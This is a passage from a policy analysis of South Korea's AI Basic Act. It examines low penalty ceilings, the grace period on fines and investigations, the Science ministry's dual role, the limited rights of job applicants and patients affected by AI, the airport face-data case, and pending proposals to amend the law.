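The Assembly chose a low ceiling for penalties in the AI Basic Act, although Korean law allows higher ones elsewhere. The 2023 revision of the Personal Information Protection Act, for example, allowed penalties of up to 3% of a company's total turnover for serious breaches.

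### The draft decree and the grace period

Industry began asking for weaker enforcement before the Act took effect. In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker and former scientist, introduced a bill to delay the Act's enforcement by three years. The bill failed to win support in committee, and in July the ministry denied that it had decided on a three-year deferral. The Human Rights Commission then urged the Assembly to consider any postponement carefully.

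In September 2025 the ministry released a draft enforcement decree together with plans for a grace period on fines, which was another way to delay sanctions. Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes a promise in official documents of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min, a privacy counsel who advises businesses, called the resulting regime "largely an empty shell". Min's criticism supports Oh's view and comes from outside the campaign groups.

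The Ministry of Science and ICT opened the draft for formal comment from 12 November to 22 December and set the grace period for fines at one year or more. Campaigners objected to this delay and to what the draft left out. Lee gives the example of Hyundai Steel, which had deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant that August. Critics said the robots monitored workers, but the draft would probably not have treated them as high-impact AI because it generally excluded surveillance that poses no direct physical danger.

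Technology companies thought the same draft asked too much of them. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications firms, objected to the draft's requirements on transparency and impact assessment and wanted separate duties for developers and deployers. Jinbonet and its allies had also asked for this separation in 2024, but they wanted to add duties for deployers. On the last day of the comment period, BSA (2025), which represents software companies, wrote that the ministry had still not resolved its earlier concerns. Park reports that these included compulsory outside certification and the ministry's powers of investigation.

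Korean start-ups feared investigations more than fines. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* describes the industry's worry that a single investigation could cripple a small firm. Asia Business Daily reports that at a parliamentary audit on 29 October, Hwang again asked for looser rules, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the ministry was considering a grace period for investigations too.

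The ministry adopted that idea in January 2026. For at least a year, it would impose no fines and investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. The duties themselves took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Counting from that date, the minimum period ends on 22 January 2027, but the ministry can extend it.

The exception for human rights abuses could in principle cover the harms Oh describes, but it will be hard to use when those harms are hidden. If hiring software systematically marks down women, the evidence is likely to be in the supplier's test results and the employer's records. An outsider may need an investigation to get that evidence, but the ministry will investigate only if the case already looks serious.

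The ministry defends light sanctions by arguing that companies need time to adapt and that early penalties could slow a young industry. It says it will use the grace period to help companies meet their duties. Its argument is stronger because it published most of its final guidelines on the day the Act took effect. The presidential AI council has said that developers should have had enough time before then to invest in safety. Fining a start-up for misreading rules it had only just received would have been unfair.

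But these reasons support only a temporary delay, and the 30 million won ceiling is permanent. They also don't justify giving Naver or Google the same maximum fine as a start-up. A turnover-based fine, which rises with a company's size, could have addressed the concern for small firms. Park suggests that American technology companies also influenced the rules, because the government listened to them carefully to avoid trade friction and keep access to their technology.

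The ministry's policy ruled out any fine in 2026. An investigation or a corrective order remained possible, but neither appears in Park's account, which runs to March 2026. The Act's enforcement powers were therefore still largely untested, although an exceptional investigation could have followed later in the year.

### One ministry as promoter and regulator

The Science ministry decides when to investigate, whether to order a correction and how long to waive fines. It also runs much of the state's support for the AI industry. Chang and colleagues report that civic groups questioned whether a ministry biased towards industry should be in charge. While the earlier bill was before the Assembly, Chang and colleagues write, the ministry told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views".

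A ministry that both promotes and regulates AI has some advantages, such as technical staff and regular contact with developers, and promoting an industry does not always conflict with making it safe. The two goals conflict most clearly when enforcement would cost companies money. The ministry sided with the companies when it introduced the grace period by administrative decision, after a bill to delay the law had failed. That decision is better evidence of bias than the remark from the closed meetings.

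The Human Rights Commission has no formal role in enforcement. In May 2024 it published a human rights assessment tool for AI, but Chang and colleagues say the ministry ignored it. In December 2025 the commission recommended that the ministry revise the draft decree to protect human dignity and other rights, but the ministry did not have to follow the advice.

EU law gives such bodies more power and requires national authorities that supervise AI to act independently and without bias. Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand the documents that the Act requires for high-risk AI when they need them for their work. If the documents do not establish whether a breach has occurred, the bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. A rule like Article 77 in South Korea would let the Commission examine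 a suspect hiring system without waiting for the Science ministry to open a case.

Min expects privacy law to provide the meaningful oversight that the Act does not. In February 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission, a separate regulator, announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible privacy breaches, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But the commission can act only where personal information is used, so it cannot deal with every failure of safety or human oversight under the AI Basic Act.

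## What people harmed by AI can do under the Act

Oh writes in the APC article that the Act defines people affected by AI but contains "no provisions for their rights or remedies". The Act counts people as affected if an AI product or service significantly affects their life, physical safety or fundamental rights. This includes job applicants whom an employer screens with AI, even if they don't use the software themselves.

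The February 2025 report shows that Oh's wording is slightly too strong. Chang and colleagues repeat the charge, but also list two relevant provisions among the Act's improvements on the government's earlier bill. Under Article 3, which sets out basic principles, affected persons should receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the reasons behind an AI decision, as far as technically and reasonably possible. The Act also lets affected persons and other interested parties file reports and complaints. It would be more accurate to say that affected persons may be unable to enforce their right to an explanation, and that the Act gives them no way to get a decision changed or to claim compensation.

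### A principle without a procedure

Suppose a company buys software that grades job interviews, then rejects an applicant who gets a low grade. The applicant cites Article 3 and asks for an explanation. The article does not specify whether the employer or the software's developer must answer, how soon, or in how much detail. If both refuse, the Act sets no penalty. None of the Act's binding duties expressly requires anyone to explain a result to an affected person. The explanation plan in Article 34 comes closest, but that article does not mention affected persons.

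The principle could still help indirectly, since a court might use it to interpret the vaguer duties or to decide whether a company had been careless. Chang Yeo-kyung told the Korean Journal of Health Equity in January 2026 that including affected persons in the Act's definitions and principles was worthwhile, even without specific protections. Chang added in a later interview, published as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, that the law still does not specify how people can obtain an explanation or challenge a decision. The applicant would have to bring a lawsuit over one lost job, with an uncertain result, to find out whether Article 3 helps.

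The right to complain is easier to use but achieves less. Even if the Science ministry acts on a complaint and orders the developer to correct a breach, it cannot use that power to make the employer reconsider the applicant.

Chung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, made much the same criticism as Oh at the Seoul seminar of 16 November 2026. According to Kim Dong-won, Chung said the Act deals too little with redress and compensation, and called for discussion of how to connect it with existing damages law and insurance. Chung also warned against adding regulation before assessing its social and economic effects. Chung's criticism is useful support for Oh because Chung is outside the campaign and cautious about regulation.

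### Employers and hospitals as "users"

Most of the operators' duties protect users, and the ministry's 2026 guidelines treat many employers and hospitals as users.

AI business operators include firms that use another developer's AI to provide products or services. Park writes that people had expected this group to include companies that use AI on other people, which EU law calls deployers. The ministry worried about burdening every industry, so it interpreted the definition as covering mainly firms that resell AI or build it into what they sell. An employer that buys hiring software is therefore a user, whom the developer must inform and protect.

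Park gives the example of a developer of hiring software, a start-up that resells it, a company that buys it, and a job applicant. Under EU law, the developer and the hiring company both have duties meant to protect the applicant. Under the ministry's reading, the developer and the start-up have duties to the hiring company, and nobody has a duty to the applicant.

The enforcement decree lets operators give users the required notice about high-impact AI in a contract or a manual, so a line in the sales contract could satisfy the rule without the applicant ever seeing it. The guideline on operators' duties also calls for efforts to compensate users after an incident. But the hiring company could already claim under its contract with the supplier, while the applicant has no contract with either the developer or the reseller.

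Park thinks the ministry's background in telecommunications added to the confusion. Telephone companies have power over their customers, so telecoms law protects the customer. AI developers rarely have such power over a hospital or a large employer. Park prefers a comparison with environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, including people who never bought it.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent. When the AI does not directly affect the user, they recommend that operators consider affected persons in their user protection plans. They also suggest that developers collect affected persons' opinions every three or six months. Park finds no basis in the statute for these recommendations and doubts that developers can follow them. But Park points out that the guidelines do not bind the courts, and that the statute's wording fits an employer using AI better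 than a firm developing it. A rejected applicant could therefore still argue in court that the employer is an operator.

Chang calls the exemption for these users the Act's biggest problem. In Chang's example, the telecoms company KT adapts a global firm's model and sells it to a hospital. The Act's duties apply to KT but not to the hospital, so a patient whom the AI misdiagnoses cannot use the Act to demand an explanation from the hospital. Chang also describes a public institution that, when asked why it had rejected an applicant, replied only that its software came from another company and had given a grade of B. Chang does not name the institution, which makes the story hard to check, but the ministry's reading of the Act would allow that answer. The hospital example considers only the AI Basic Act, and medical law gives hospitals separate duties to their patients.

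Park and Chang agree that the law should protect affected persons but disagree about what it should require of employers and hospitals. Park would require them to disclose that they use AI, and would start compulsory impact assessments with public bodies. For now, Park would remove most other duties, such as real-time human oversight, and leave them to the laws of each sector. Chang wants hospitals and employers to explain their decisions and keep records that regulators can inspect. Chang also supports sector laws, in areas such as health and labour, but wants them to add protection that a general law cannot provide.

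### What the rejected applicant can ask for

Korea's Personal Information Protection Act helps a rejected job applicant more than the AI Basic Act does, but only if no person took part in the decision. Its Article 37-2 covers decisions that a fully automated system makes by processing personal information. If the software rejects everyone below a certain grade and nobody reviews the list, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the decision.

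The applicant may also be able to refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The employer must then set it aside or have a person reconsider it, unless there is a good reason not to. The applicant has no right to refuse if the decision is based on their consent, a statute or a contract. Employers commonly ask applicants to consent to data processing, so the right to an explanation is more dependable. Both rights are against the employer, which the AI Basic Act leaves out.

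If a manager considers the grades and makes the final decision, Article 37-2 does not apply. The software probably also falls outside the AI Basic Act's high-impact category, so its developer would not have the duties that Act sets for high-impact AI. An employer could try to avoid both laws by having someone approve the software's list, even if that person never disagrees with it. An applicant who suspected this would have trouble proving it without the employer's records.

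Chang and colleagues use a case from Serbia to show that human review can achieve little. Social workers there had to review the entries in an automated welfare system, but a woman still lost her benefits after the system counted about 170 euros in donations for her daughter's funeral as regular income. Chang suggests following the EU's directive on platform work, which extends protection to decisions that are not fully automated and gives workers' representatives a right to information.

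Article 37-2 also excludes automatic administrative decisions that a specific statute permits. That exception was small when Chang and colleagues wrote, because in late 2024 only a law on imported food provided for such decisions.

These rights don't help an applicant who does not know that the employer used AI. Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who described companies' doubts at the November seminar, said people need to know AI was used before they can question a result or seek redress. Article 37-2 requires organisations to publish the criteria and procedures for fully automated decisions. But when a manager makes the final decision, neither Korean law clearly requires the employer to disclose that it used AI.

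EU law would give the same applicant more information. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an employer must tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, an applicant who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the employer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions a manager makes based on the software's output. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority.

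These European rights are limited too. Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new interview, a human review or compensation, so the employer could explain that the software had given low marks for experience and let the rejection stand. Under Article 85, the authority must take complaints into account but does not have to settle each person's dispute, so this right is not much stronger than the Korean right to complain. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove that AI had caused a loss.

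The EU has since adopted the proposed delay, so its high-risk rules will not apply to hiring AI until December 2027, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help job applicants before then, and for now the two AI laws differ less in practice than in their wording.

### The airport face data

A right to sue does little for people who cannot show what happened to them. The clearest Korean example began before the AI Basic Act. The Ministry of Justice planned to install AI in airport immigration halls to recognise travellers' faces and track "abnormal" behaviour. Campaigners got the project stopped, but according to Chang's interview with the Heinrich Böll Foundation, contractors had by then trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records, including facial images and nationalities.

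Korean newspapers reported the same figure in October 2021. The Personal Information Protection Commission accepted that the ministry had used the data. In April 2022 it disagreed with the campaigners and found that immigration law allowed this, but it fined the ministry 1 million won for not disclosing that it had passed the data to contractors.

The campaigners filed a constitutional complaint, tried mediation and requested a public audit. To bring the constitutional case, the complainants had to show that their own data had been in the training set. Only the state could confirm this, and it refused.

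Chang says the Constitutional Court dismissed the case in early 2026 because the project had ended and no violation was continuing. This account comes from the losing side. If it is accurate, the court did not decide whether the state had used the data lawfully, and the complainants did not lose for lack of proof. They could not get the records, and their success in stopping the project removed the grounds for their case. The contractors kept intellectual property from the project and, according to Chang, promoted the technology's export to the United States.

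The AI Basic Act would have done little for people harmed by AI, because it gives them no right to find out whether a developer has trained AI on their data.

People have had more success where a regulator established the facts first. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot that it had trained on private messages without proper permission. The privacy commission penalised the company for a breach in April 2021, but a court did not award damages to people whose data had been used until August 2025. According to the editors' notes to Chang's January 2026 interview, this was the first such award. Chang recalls that when the commission asked how many of the people were under 14, the company said it did not keep records.

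Future claims about training data may be harder to win. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act to let organisations develop AI with personal data they have lawfully collected, as Kwon (2026) explains in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*. The privacy commission must approve the project, which must serve a public interest and be impossible to do with anonymised or pseudonymised data. The change takes effect six months after promulgation. People could then no longer win just by showing that they had not agreed to the new use. The approval process would at least leave a record of the project, which the airport complainants did not have.

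### Proposals to change the law

The presidential AI council has already accepted part of the criticism. In Item 34 of its national AI Action Plan, completed in February 2026, the council told the Science ministry to amend the Act to protect affected persons instead of users. It also asked for a clearer division of duties among developers, distributors and deployers, which Jinbonet and its allies had sought in 2024. Park sits on the council and chaired the group whose draft served as a prototype for Item 34, so the plan and Park's article are not independent.

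Item 34 would only partly help the rejected applicant. If the Assembly replaced "user" with "affected person" and changed nothing else, the developer would have to inform and protect the applicant, but the employer would still have no duties. The applicant would also need a procedure for obtaining an explanation, which is not among the amendments Park lists.

The ministry set up a 50-member study group in late March 2026, with separate divisions for scholars, industry and civic groups. A smaller working group began turning its ideas into legal text in September, according to Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea. The ministry aimed to make changes in the last quarter of the year. An official at the agency running the work said the group might write two versions of an article where members strongly disagreed. This gives campaigners a better chance of being heard than they had in 2024, but the ministry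 does not have to adopt their version.

The Act's treatment of employers is likely to be disputed. In October a business federation proposed 19 changes to the Act and objected to rules that treat a company's internal AI like a service for customers, Park Dong-hae of the Busan Ilbo reports. A broad exemption for internal AI could include software that screens job applicants. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers instead want the high-impact category to include AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management, according to An (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Their bill would cover more decisions about workers, but An mentions no new right to challenge them.

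The AI Basic Society bill, which Cha Ji-ho proposed in September 2026, comes closer to what Oh wants. Kim Mi-jeong reports that it would give everyone the right to demand an explanation of an AI judgment, object to it, have it reviewed and seek redress. A new subcommittee would investigate violations of these rights and issue corrective orders. The bill covers labour, health, education, finance and welfare, but its sponsors describe it as a special law on public services and citizens' rights. It would probably help applicants to public institutions, but it is less clear whether it would help people rejected by private companies.

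The table compares the two proposals with Oh's demands, using Park's list for Item 34 and Kim Mi-jeong's report for the bill.

| Oh's demand | Item 34 | AI Basic Society bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ban some AI practices | Not included | None reported |
| Widen the high-impact category | No; would exclude general-purpose models | Adds assessments of high-risk AI before use |
| Strengthen penalties | Not included | Corrective orders; no fines reported |
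| Give affected persons rights and remedies | Makes them the protected group | Explanation, objection, review and redress |
| Disclose training data | Not included | None reported |
| Cover defence and security AI | Not included | None reported |

The media regulator is planning a third measure, a law to protect users of AI services. Park Jun-ho of the Electronic Times reported in September that it would include rights to refuse AI and to demand an explanation. An outline presented on 30 November deals mainly with chatbots and AI agents, and proposes penalties linked to a company's turnover. Seo Hyo-bin of iNews24 reports that the lawyer Kim Ha-na, speaking at the same event, called for companies to keep records, give users access to them and bear the burden of proof. Those changes would address the problem the airport complainants faced. But the planned law is for users, so it might not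 cover a job applicant whom an employer grades with AI. Industry speakers objected that the law could duplicate existing rules.

*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 6 November the presidential AI council decided the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before creating new ones. The council made an exception for defence and security AI, for which the government will seek a separate law. That law would partly answer Oh's objection to the defence exemption, depending on what it requires. The general rule favours the working group's amendments over the AI Basic Society bill, although the Assembly can still pass the bill without the government's support. If the Assembly does not pass it, the rights to review and redress will depend on whether the ministry adds them to its own amendments.
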